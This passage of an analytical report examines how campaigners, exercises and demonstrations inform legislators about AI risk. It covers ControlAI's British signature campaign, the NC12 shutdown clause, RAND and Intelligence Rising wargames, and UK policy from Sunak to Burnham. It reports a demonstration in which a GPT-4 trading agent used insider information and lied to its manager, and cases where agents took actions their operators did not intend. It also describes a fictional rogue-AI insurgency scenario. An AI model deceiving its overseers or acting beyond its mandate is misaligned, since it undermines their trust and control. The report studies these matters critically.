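The two rates suggest that later meetings went much better than early ones. A third of the first 70 meetings is about 23 signatures, and 48.5% of all 160 is about 78. If ControlAI counted the same way both times, about 55 of the last 90 meetings, or roughly 60%, produced a signature. The briefers may have become more persuasive, but they were also relying more on introductions from supporters, who presumably sent them to sympathetic colleagues. Some people from the early meetings may also have taken months to sign.

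The accounts differ on when the campaign began. lgonza dates it from December 2024. García Martínez writes that ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians and asking for signatures in September 2024 and was doing so systematically from November. The campaign gathered nearly eight signatures a month up to May 2026 if it began in December, or about six if it began in September.

### Did growth speed up after 40 or 50 supporters?

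García Martínez thinks the campaign passed a threshold. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, because each had to take a risk that no colleague had taken. The next 30 or 40 came steadily, one briefing after another. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to get and each new signature took less effort.

The published totals partly support this. The campaign had roughly 23 signatures from briefings in mid-May 2025 and passed 100 around December, a rate of about 11 a month. García Martínez did not get them by briefing more politicians. She briefed about 55 new parliamentarians in the nine months to February 2026, after 70 in the previous six to eight. But the campaign took until May 2026 to get from 100 to 125, about five a month, and at the end of July Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*,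 still put the number at "more than 125". A campaign that had begun to spread by itself should not have slowed so soon. Perhaps it had already reached most of the politicians willing to sign, or perhaps ControlAI had moved on to asking for a prohibition and was putting less effort into collecting signatures for regulation.

Besides colleagues' example, emails from constituents could explain the fast period. By lgonza's count, ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which led directly to only five or ten signatures, or at best one per thousand emails. The emails may have had a larger indirect effect, since an MP who has received twenty of them has a reason to accept a meeting. The emails increased mainly in the second half of 2025, when signatures also increased.

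García Martínez herself points to two outside causes. AI was doing more visible harm, above all through sexualised deepfakes, and people were encountering it more often in daily life. Press coverage also rose, some of it about the campaign.

The most dramatic incidents, AISI's findings on Mythos in April 2026 and the Hugging Face breach in July, came too late to explain the fast period, though they could have affected what politicians did afterwards. Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that she could not believe how far down her news feed she had to scroll to find the Hugging Face attack. She seems to have taken the attack as a reason to campaign harder, but she was already convinced.

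### What a 48.5% conversion rate implies

The conversion rate only describes legislators who agreed to a meeting, so it doesn't show that half would sign if ControlAI briefed every legislator in Britain.

Suppose Britain's legislatures have 1,700 members, and ControlAI has met 160 of them and persuaded 78 (48.5%) to sign. The other 1,540 have declined, ignored the emails or never received one. If they are like the first group, briefing them all would produce about 750 more signatures. If they are busier or more sceptical, and only one in twenty would sign, it would produce 77. The 48.5% figure is equally compatible with both. The true number is probably well below 750, since people seldom give 45 minutes to a subject they think is nonsense. To narrow the range, ControlAI could pick 100 members at random, press each one for a meeting, and report how many of all 100 signed.

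The figure of 78 is also well below the total of 125 signatories. lgonza attributes all the signatories to the 160-odd meetings, but the conversion rate excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting started. These figures imply that about 47 people, more than a third of the total, signed without being persuaded by a briefing. That number is higher if some of the 160 meetings were follow-ups or involved only staff.

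Those 47 politicians signed without a briefing, so some of the 78 who were briefed probably would have too. In Zelizer's experiment with state legislators, about three in five of those who cosponsored a bill after a briefing would have done so anyway. The share may be quite different for ControlAI's campaign. According to lgonza, when ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. There would have been no statement to sign without the campaign, so it is fair to credit ControlAI with most of the 125 signatures. It is much less clear how much the meetings added to the effect of the emails.

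Before the campaign started, staffers and MPs told García Martínez that nobody would put their name to a statement containing the word "extinction", but dozens of politicians were willing to right after hearing the full case.

lgonza also writes that ControlAI has reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. This is too high. If 125 people are 8.9% of the total, the total is about 1,404. The House of Commons has 650 seats, which leaves 754, roughly the size of the House of Lords and nothing else. So the calculation seems to count signatories from the devolved legislatures but leave out those legislatures' other members. At the time Scotland had 129 seats, Northern Ireland 90 and Wales 60. The Lords has no fixed size, but it has had between about 750 and 850 members in recent years. With all of them included, 125 signatories are 7.0–7.4% of the total, and the 93 at Westminster are 6.2–6.6%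 of the two Houses.

### Comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate, with fewer staff and fewer advantages. They declare a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and has ControlAI staff among its founders, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They took much of their data on the campaign from ControlAI, and they end by recommending that donors fund it.

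Two of the eight campaigns did not seek parliamentarians' signatures. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from 223,737 voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months. A third, the anti-poverty charity Results UK, counts members of parliamentary groups over 40 years. The remaining five recruited MPs, so their rates can be compared with ControlAI's. The figures in the last column below come from simple division.

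| Campaign | Aim | MPs recruited | Time | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 7 |
| ControlAI | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | about 46 | 16 months | 3 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 192 | 5.5 years | 3 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Opposition to net zero policies | about 50 | 3 years | 1 to 2 |
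| Conservative Environment Network | Environmental principles for Conservatives | 130 at its peak | 15 years | under 1 |

ControlAI recruited MPs at about the same pace as Zero Hour and at less than half the pace of the People's Pledge. It does better in lgonza's assessment because the assessment counts everyone who signed, and nearly two-thirds of ControlAI's signatories sit in the Lords or a devolved legislature.

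ControlAI's record is still respectable by comparison. About three people did its parliamentary work in Britain. The People's Pledge had a similar number, but it had a wealthy Labour donor as its chair, Boris Johnson's signature within ten days and a public that already favoured a referendum. The Big Ask had perhaps 120 to 150 staff, a coalition of more than 100 organisations and a subject everyone had heard of. MPs could also support it more easily, by signing an early day motion, which is a formal way to register an opinion. But the Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008 and the People's Pledge at least contributed to the referendum it wanted, while ControlAI's signatures have not yet led to a law.

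lgonza also counted the competition. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, British ministers' published diaries show at least 530 meetings with the AI industry and its supporters. The science and technology department accounted for 314 of them, about five a week. In that department's meetings on AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind alone had 37 meetings there, against 28 for everyone outside industry. ControlAI had none there, and about one with ministers anywhere in government.

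These numbers measure access to ministers, not the content of the meetings. Many of the 530 meetings may have been about data centres or jobs, without any mention of extinction risk. As lgonza acknowledges, meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and ControlAI has mostly approached ordinary members instead. The count is also incomplete, because nobody has to disclose informal contacts or meetings with special advisers.

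### Canada, Germany and the US Congress

ControlAI has used the same method abroad, where the records are less detailed. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI in March, reported that it had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries. In Canada and Germany combined, the total had risen from about 50 to more than 100 in two months, with one staff member in each country. By May, according to lgonza, the staff member in Canada had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months.

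The most substantial result abroad is a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament, which Andrea attributes to ControlAI's work, though hearings don't commit a parliament to act. Witnesses from ControlAI included Andrea, a colleague, and Connor Leahy, who directs its American work. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also testified, as did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another group that warns of extinction. There were other witnesses, but those Andrea names are largely from the campaign and its allies. If the briefings led to the hearings, they gave legislators more access to one side of an expert dispute. That may have been worth doing, especially if industry was already well represented.

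By May 2026, ControlAI's US team, equivalent to little more than one full-time person, had briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 congressional offices, over about nine months. That is about one office in six but only about 3% of the 535 voting members. ControlAI's page about its American work combines the two groups into more than 100 "members of Congress and staff", which sounds more impressive than 18 members. ControlAI has also helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. For comparison with ControlAI's staffing, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, according to a count that García Martínez quotes.

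In America ControlAI asks for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence. It does not support a moratorium on AI data centres, and it opposes deregulation, because it thinks either would leave the extinction risk in place. The early results show that politicians in other countries will agree to meetings, but none of these accounts includes a conversion rate outside Britain, so it is too early to accept Andrea's claim that the method works across borders.

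### Are signatures worth much?

Politicians risk very little by signing a statement, and the British one is even safer to sign than it looks. Signatories acknowledge only that eminent people have said AI might cause human extinction, and they don't have to agree. The statement's one demand is that the government keep a promise it had already made, which a loyal Labour MP can easily support. García Martínez replies that early supporters did feel they were taking a risk, and that many went on to make speeches and write articles. There is better evidence of commitment from September 2026, when more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A ban goes much further than the statement. If most of the 70 were among the campaign's Westminster signatories, then a large share of those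 signatures reflected real commitment.

Supporters can also want different things. Berger told Ahmed that success for her would include large investment in Britain's own AI capabilities and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. Someone whose main concern is dependence on American and Chinese models can sign the same statement as someone who wants development to stop.

Talk of extinction may put some politicians off, and the campaign's records are poorly suited to detecting this, because those who find the idea absurd are the least likely to accept a meeting. García Martínez replies that over 100 people signed despite the warnings, and that an adviser who believes humanity is in danger doesn't help politicians by hiding it. The signatures don't settle the matter, since a milder statement about cyberattacks might have attracted 300, but her argument for honesty holds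 however many people signed. ControlAI could have randomly assigned members to one of two wordings, but García Martínez didn't want to soften a message she considers true in response to a few discouraging comments.

Another complaint is that a campaigner's briefing is not neutral advice. ControlAI chooses which scientists to quote, and it treats as settled that nobody can develop superintelligence safely, which many experts dispute. García Martínez doesn't pretend to be neutral. She argues that technology companies already lobby the same people about AI's benefits, and that several members told her it was refreshing to hear about the risks. She also says that she gives every party the same message and admits when a question is outside her expertise. These habits make her a more trustworthy advocate, but a legislator trying to judge the likelihood of loss of control would still need to hear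 from someone who thinks ControlAI is wrong.

The most serious objection is that the people ControlAI briefs don't decide anything. British governments usually control the Commons, and ministers write most laws. ControlAI answers that the issue has to become common knowledge before any government will act, and that backbenchers can press ministers with questions, debates and amendments.

### What became of amendment NC12

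Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP who has signed ControlAI's statement, tabled NC12 on 18 March 2026 as a new clause in a government bill on cyber security. He drafted it with ControlAI's help. On 2 June, in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), he said Britain must prepare for two types of emergency, one involving climate and nature and the other involving AI and data centres. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, he told The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts".

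Eleven MPs co-sponsored the clause. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. The full text appears in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would have allowed regulations giving the secretary of state power to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems running in one, if three conditions held:

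1. Something had compromised an important network or information system.
2. An AI system had caused the compromise or contributed to it.
3. The compromise carried a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The secretary of state would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of giving such an order. Data centres would have had to rehearse for emergencies and install the equipment needed to comply. Every six months the government would also have reported on possible causes of an AI emergency, including superintelligent AI.

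ControlAI is generous in describing the clause as defining superintelligence, possibly for the first time in any law. The clause's list of definitions doesn't include superintelligence. The word appears at the end, as one example of the dangerous systems that the six-monthly reports would have to cover. A British off-switch would also have limited reach. If the dangerous model were running in Virginia, a minister in London could cut off some of its uses in Britain but could not shut the model down.

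The Commons debated the clause on 16 June 2026 together with many other amendments. Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026) records that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, recognised Sobel's concerns but thought the bill already dealt with them. The bill let the secretary of state give orders to regulated organisations, such as to stop using an AI model and isolate it, when a compromised network, or the threat of one, put national security at risk. This was a reasonable answer to part of the proposal, but it did not deal with the rehearsals, the shutdown equipment or the regular reports on superintelligence, which would arguably have added most.

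Sobel asked for a meeting, and Narayan said he would be delighted. The House never voted on NC12. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, MPs rejected three other amendments in votes and then passed the bill without a division. The first of those votes, on a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology, gives some idea of how a vote on NC12 would have gone. The amendment lost by 255 to 77, and Hansard lists Sobel and five of NC12's seven Labour co-sponsors as voting with the government.

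The bill then went to the House of Lords, where members proposed more changes concerning AI. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which covers amendments tabled up to 26 August, includes one from Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones to find out whether the bill's rules for digital services cover AI models.

Sobel meanwhile moved on to a more ambitious proposal, a bill to ban superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on 8 September that American legislators had a similar proposal. A week later, the 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the ban. The government replied that it was not the right approach.

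## Crisis exercises and live demonstrations for officials

García Martínez found it hard to argue with politicians who were unimpressed by today's AI. Some organisations try to get around this problem with exercises or demonstrations. In a tabletop exercise, officials decide together how to respond to an invented crisis. In a live demonstration, they watch a real AI model do something worrying. An exercise can involve AI far more capable than any that exists, while a demonstration is limited to what existing models do.

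### A robot insurgency in two hours

RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, runs exercises about "the day after" artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, but AGI often means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these exercises in detail.

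Ten to sixteen people take part, and they don't need to prepare. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The others play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. Each represents the interests of their post but doesn't have to imitate the person who holds it. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

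In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a huge cyberattack that has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and the intelligence agencies cannot tell who is responsible. The players question the expert and then discuss what to recommend to the president.

In all four sessions that Smith and colleagues describe, players wanted above all to know who was behind the attack, because the best responses to the different suspects were incompatible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks before the AI spread. Players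 also looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They wanted to shut down the most vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could do it.

The second turn takes place a week later. The expert confirms that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. Players in every session tried to counterattack, with ideas ranging from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In one session, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communication networks any such plan would need. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and neither could agree on whether civilians should destroy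 machines that might be dangerous.

The exercise has no winners or losers. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to reconsider what they recommended in the first turn, and in some sessions also asks what the government could have done beforehand. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from different sessions. From these four sessions, they listed things players wished they had, including a quick way to trace AI-enabled attacks, backups for critical infrastructure, and a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI.

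### RAND's other exercises

The four sessions had 50 players, of whom seven were current or former senior decision-makers in the US government and ten were current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. One session had only current and former officials, while another had one current or former official and 11 analysts. When Smith and colleagues report what players in all the sessions wanted, they are describing the views of analysts at least as much as those of officials. This mix matters little for collecting ideas, but it makes the sessions weaker evidence of how a real government would behave.

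Rich Girven, one of the organisers, reported that RAND had run 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 13 players each time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of sessions.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within twelve months, and an American company claims it has already built AGI and asks Washington for immediate support. RAND ran the scenario six times. According to Girven, even experienced policymakers struggled, and they wanted a credible way to check the company's claim. AISI does something close to this for British ministers.

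*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions of a crisis exercise with 119 participants, including senior government officials. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with the help of AI, causing a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. These would also be useful in a natural pandemic, so a government could adopt them without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

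The newest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job very quickly. This is unsurprising, since the designers had written the games to model profound economic disruption.

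### Intelligence Rising

In RAND's robot scenario, the AI agents turn out to be responsible whatever the players recommend in the first turn. Players have more influence over events in Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in the late 2010s. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the game.

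Players form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions of almost any kind, without knowing what the other teams have chosen. Each team also divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", a chart of which advances in AI depend on which others. The facilitator then works out the results of all the choices together, using each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power. A team might spend a turn on safety research, for instance, and find that a rival has used the same turn to pull ahead.

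The paper draws on 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024. *Intelligence Rising*, a page from CSER, the Cambridge centre that helped develop the game, describes it as training for "present and future decision-makers", a term that could include anyone from graduate students to cabinet ministers.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues interviewed the game's three senior facilitators rather than analysing transcripts or players' answers. A specialist in drawing out expert judgment led the interviews. The facilitators recalled that international agreements often emerged but were often fragile, that cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and that an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. They concluded that races to build advanced AI are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe.

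The facilitators' conclusion about races is weaker evidence than it looks, because the designers built the race into the game and one of their stated purposes was to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. The facilitators' observation about agreements is more informative, because rival teams did not have to negotiate. But the facilitators decided what happened after each move, so their own views could influence whether an agreement held.

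### Exercises by governments

In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI scenarios with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the resulting CIGI report, describes its findings as preliminary but urges governments to assess and address the most challenging scenarios immediately, because they are becoming more plausible and could arrive soon.

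Finance ministers have since taken up the idea. After the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October 2026, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the group intended to hold tabletop drills on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). Officials had not announced a date. Sellers (2026) reported in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* that the drills will deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks on banks. The ministers have chosen a risk within their own responsibilities, and such a drill could prepare them well for an attack on a payment system without teaching them anything about loss of control.

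Senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also practised for a political revolt against them after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which cites Axios.

Britain's Government Office for Science has published five scenarios for testing whether policies would hold up in different AI futures (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). Departments can use these as material for an exercise.

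### Do exercises change what officials believe?

RAND's notetakers record the issues players discuss and the capabilities and plans they want. Smith and colleagues report no measure of players' beliefs before or after the session. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had evaluated Intelligence Rising's effect on its players and would publish the results separately. Unlike Hjort and colleagues in Brazil, neither group has checked later whether policy changed.

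RAND's staff invented the 26 deaths in Los Angeles, so those deaths are no evidence that a rogue AI attack is likely. A player who leaves the session thinking such an attack more probable may have been swayed by a vivid story, or may have a better reason, such as noticing a route to disaster that had previously seemed impossible. But an exercise can provide evidence about preparedness. If seven former senior decision-makers can't say how the government would shut down a fleet of infected robots, there is probably no good plan for doing it.

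Girven answers the charge that the scenarios are speculative by saying that the goal is preparedness rather than prediction, which fits this distinction. Smith and colleagues also say openly that they chose to emphasise loss of control. They argue that the potential harm is large enough to justify studying it, even though nobody knows what form loss of control would take. Several of the donors they list, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, have long funded work on AI risk, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

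The reply works less well when people use exercises to support forecasts. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) drew partly on wargames to write *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI. They aimed for predictive accuracy. They say they "weren’t trying to reach any particular ending", and they added a more hopeful ending after finishing the first. This is some protection against a conclusion fixed in advance, but the players' choices still aren't data about the future. If someone based a new exercise on the story, its players would be reacting to assumptions that came partly from earlier players.

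Group discussion may also push players towards bolder positions than they would take alone. Writing about exercises in general, Parkes and McQuay (2021) argue in *The Use of Games in Strategic Foresight* that playing as a single team encourages this. They approve, because they think policymakers need that push to give up outdated assumptions. But after two hours a group may recommend something its members would not defend at work the next day.

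RAND could test how much the story affects players' beliefs. The expert could blame the attack on AI agents in a randomly chosen half of the sessions and on a hostile state in the other half. All players would then estimate the chance of a real loss of control within ten years. Neither version contains evidence about that chance, so a large difference between the groups would show that the story was changing beliefs. Smith and colleagues plan to vary the scenario, for example by letting players trace the attack quickly, but their purpose is to learn which capabilities would help.

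### Showing officials a misbehaving model

The best-known demonstration took place around the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Apollo Research, working with the British government taskforce that became AISI, showed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 acting as a trader for an invented investment firm, with no real money involved. The firm was under financial pressure, and the model received a tip about a coming merger. It had been told that insider trading was forbidden, but it traded on the tip anyway. When a manager asked about the trade, the model denied using the tip, though nobody had instructed it to lie.

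If an official believes that a machine would have to be evil to deceive anyone, a live demonstration answers that belief more directly than an exercise can. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, held an exhibition in Congress where university teams demonstrated AI risks to members and their staff. No organiser seems to have published a measure of what officials believed before and after such demonstrations.

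A demonstration shows that a behaviour is possible, but it can mislead people about how common the behaviour is. Suppose a model lies in one run in a thousand. Researchers who try 3,000 times have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one lie, and a minister who watches only that run can't tell that lying is rare. The minister needs to know how many situations the researchers tried, how often the behaviour appeared, and whether it persisted when they made the situation less extreme.

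Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the BBC in 2023 that his team had needed to search a little for such a scenario. He found that slightly reassuring, but said it was bad that the behaviour existed at all. His worry is reasonable even if the behaviour is rare. At one lie per thousand tasks, a model that does a million tasks a day would lie a thousand times. Most of those lies might be harmless, but a staged trade cannot show how many would cause harm.

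Briefers now rely less on staged examples. On 7 September 2026, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about several cases that summer in which AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported such incidents. The agents had been working for hours or days with little or no human involvement. These cases are stronger evidence than the Bletchley demonstration that such behaviour happens without researchers arranging it. Like the demonstration, they do not show how often it happens unless ministers also learn how many similar tasks agents completed without trouble.

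## Case history: Britain, from Sunak to Burnham

Apollo had an audience at Bletchley for its dishonest trading model because the British government had changed its approach to AI that year. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's ministers published a white paper that proposed no new AI laws and left AI to existing regulators. In November Sunak hosted foreign governments and company heads at a summit on the dangers of the most capable systems.

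### Sunak's route to the summit

On 24 May 2023 Sunak met Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Six days later all three executives signed the statement on extinction that ControlAI now uses to open its briefings. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June.

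Sunak had other advice and other motives, so the briefing may have been less effective than it looks. A month before the executives came, his government had already announced a £100 million taskforce on large AI models, intended largely to ensure that Britain could build and use them. The taskforce turned towards safety under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor whom Sunak appointed to run it in June. Hogarth had called for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" in a Financial Times essay that April. In September the taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In Downing Street, Henry de Zoete advised Sunak on AI, and Matt Clifford, another investor, helped prepare the summit.

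A prime minister chooses many of his own briefers. Hogarth's advice was predictable from his essay, so Sunak or his staff were probably at least half persuaded when they hired him. Sunak also wanted Britain to benefit from the subject, and told a technology conference in June that he hoped to make the country the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

The companies promised the government early or priority access to their models but conceded little else. In October Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate, and announced that a permanent AI Safety Institute would take over the taskforce's work.

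### How model tests become advice

Burnham, who leads a different party, told MPs in November 2026 that Sunak deserved credit for the institute, which he called a "global asset". The transcript is in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

AISI's staff test each model under a voluntary agreement with its developer. They give it tasks that human experts have also attempted, and try to bypass the safeguards meant to stop it from helping criminals. A score on a hacking exercise means little to a minister, so the staff must turn it into something a minister can act on, such as a comparison or a date.

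The AI Security Institute (AISI) compared closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. On cyber tasks, two recent open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A minister can use this gap to estimate roughly how long there is to prepare. If it also held for Mythos, the model that alarmed AISI in April 2026, attackers could have expected an open-weight equivalent between August and November. Mythos may have been too far ahead of other models for the estimate to work, but even a rough date is more useful than a test score to someone defending hospitals.

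In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, and he gave it a new team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study criminal uses of AI. The change probably also had a diplomatic purpose. Three days earlier the American vice-president, JD Vance, had complained at the Paris AI summit that people worried too much about safety.

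The new name changed the institute's work less than one might expect, because AISI had never concentrated on bias and it continued to study loss of control. But the renaming did narrow what ministers could expect to hear from their best-informed advisers. A minister who wants advice on biased systems, for example, has to look elsewhere.

### Starmer's unkept promise

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In that July's King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out a new government's plans, the government promised only to seek to establish appropriate legislation. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying a bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. The government had still not introduced one when Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in July 2026.

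Starmer had plenty of advice on AI. AISI worked inside his government throughout, and Jade Leung advised him while working there. Clifford, who had helped Sunak bring countries together to discuss AI's dangers, also advised Starmer and wrote the government's plan for using AI to produce economic growth. Starmer had given him a different question to answer, and advisers will talk mainly about growth when that is most of what a leader asks about.

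Burnham's ministers have not revived the promise. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and its copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer who trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime, and British copyright law does not stop anyone from training a superintelligence abroad, such as in California.

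### September 2026: a king, a speech and a minister

On 17 September King Charles invited about 30 executives, policymakers and researchers to Dumfries House in Scotland. A royal official had said beforehand that the King would listen rather than give his views (Stan, 2026, *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for*). But he gave a speech, in which he called the development of AI "both intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure".

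The King drew part of his argument from his guests' own industry, saying that the people who created these technologies were "now increasingly warning" that AI might develop "darker capacities". *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reports that Hassabis told the meeting AGI was a few years away and that Sarah Friar of OpenAI called for joint work on safety, but that the executives made no public commitments. The King cannot make policy, but he can make it respectable to worry about a subject, and a politician who repeats his concerns is unlikely to look eccentric.

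Five days later, Burnham was planning to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). That week he told the UN General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" in drawing up a single set of principles and standards. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* notes that he spoke hours after President Trump told the same assembly he would resist attempts to restrain AI.

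At Labour's conference the following weekend, a journalist asked Narayan about Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic and warned, in a post viewed 175 million times, that AI's builders believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Narayan answered that governments had to take such warnings from inside the companies seriously, and that "you have to harden and build your defenses". He said testing was good but "clearly insufficient". *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) also reports that Narayan was most concerned about cyberattacks, then biological and chemical weapons, and then models that go beyond their instructions. He thought the logical steps from there to an existential threat were "quite significant and severe".

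Two months before Burnham's warning, the minister responsible for AI had heard the argument about extinction and mostly didn't accept it. His policy didn't depend on the argument, because stronger defences at banks and hospitals help whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI system out of control. They do much less about a system improving itself inside a company's data centre, which soon became the prime minister's main concern.

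### Three days in November

On Saturday 28 November Burnham phoned Amodei and Hassabis. He asked both men what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace of progress worried them and what governments should do. On Sunday AISI's directors sent Burnham their letter. One of them was Henry de Zoete, Sunak's former adviser. On Monday Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of House of Commons committees question the prime minister.

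He read out two passages in which the directors expressed doubt. In the first they called it "highly uncertain" how far companies' use of AI to build AI would go. In the second they were just as unsure whether capabilities would advance faster than the ability to control them. They were more definite in another passage, which The Straits Times quoted. There they said that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

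Some of the advisers' uncertainty was lost as others repeated their message. After reading the first passage, Burnham added that recursive self-improvement appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". Byrne's transcript places this comment outside the quotation, but The Straits Times attributed it to the letter. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports Burnham as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", but doesn't mention that his advisers were highly uncertain. Still, he had read their uncertainty aloud and, unusually for a leader, had the letter published the same afternoon, so anyone could check his account against it.

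Burnham asked other countries to agree on four principles:

1. Control: AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Transparency: developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent verification: outside experts check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly while working inside the companies.
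4. AI for good: developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

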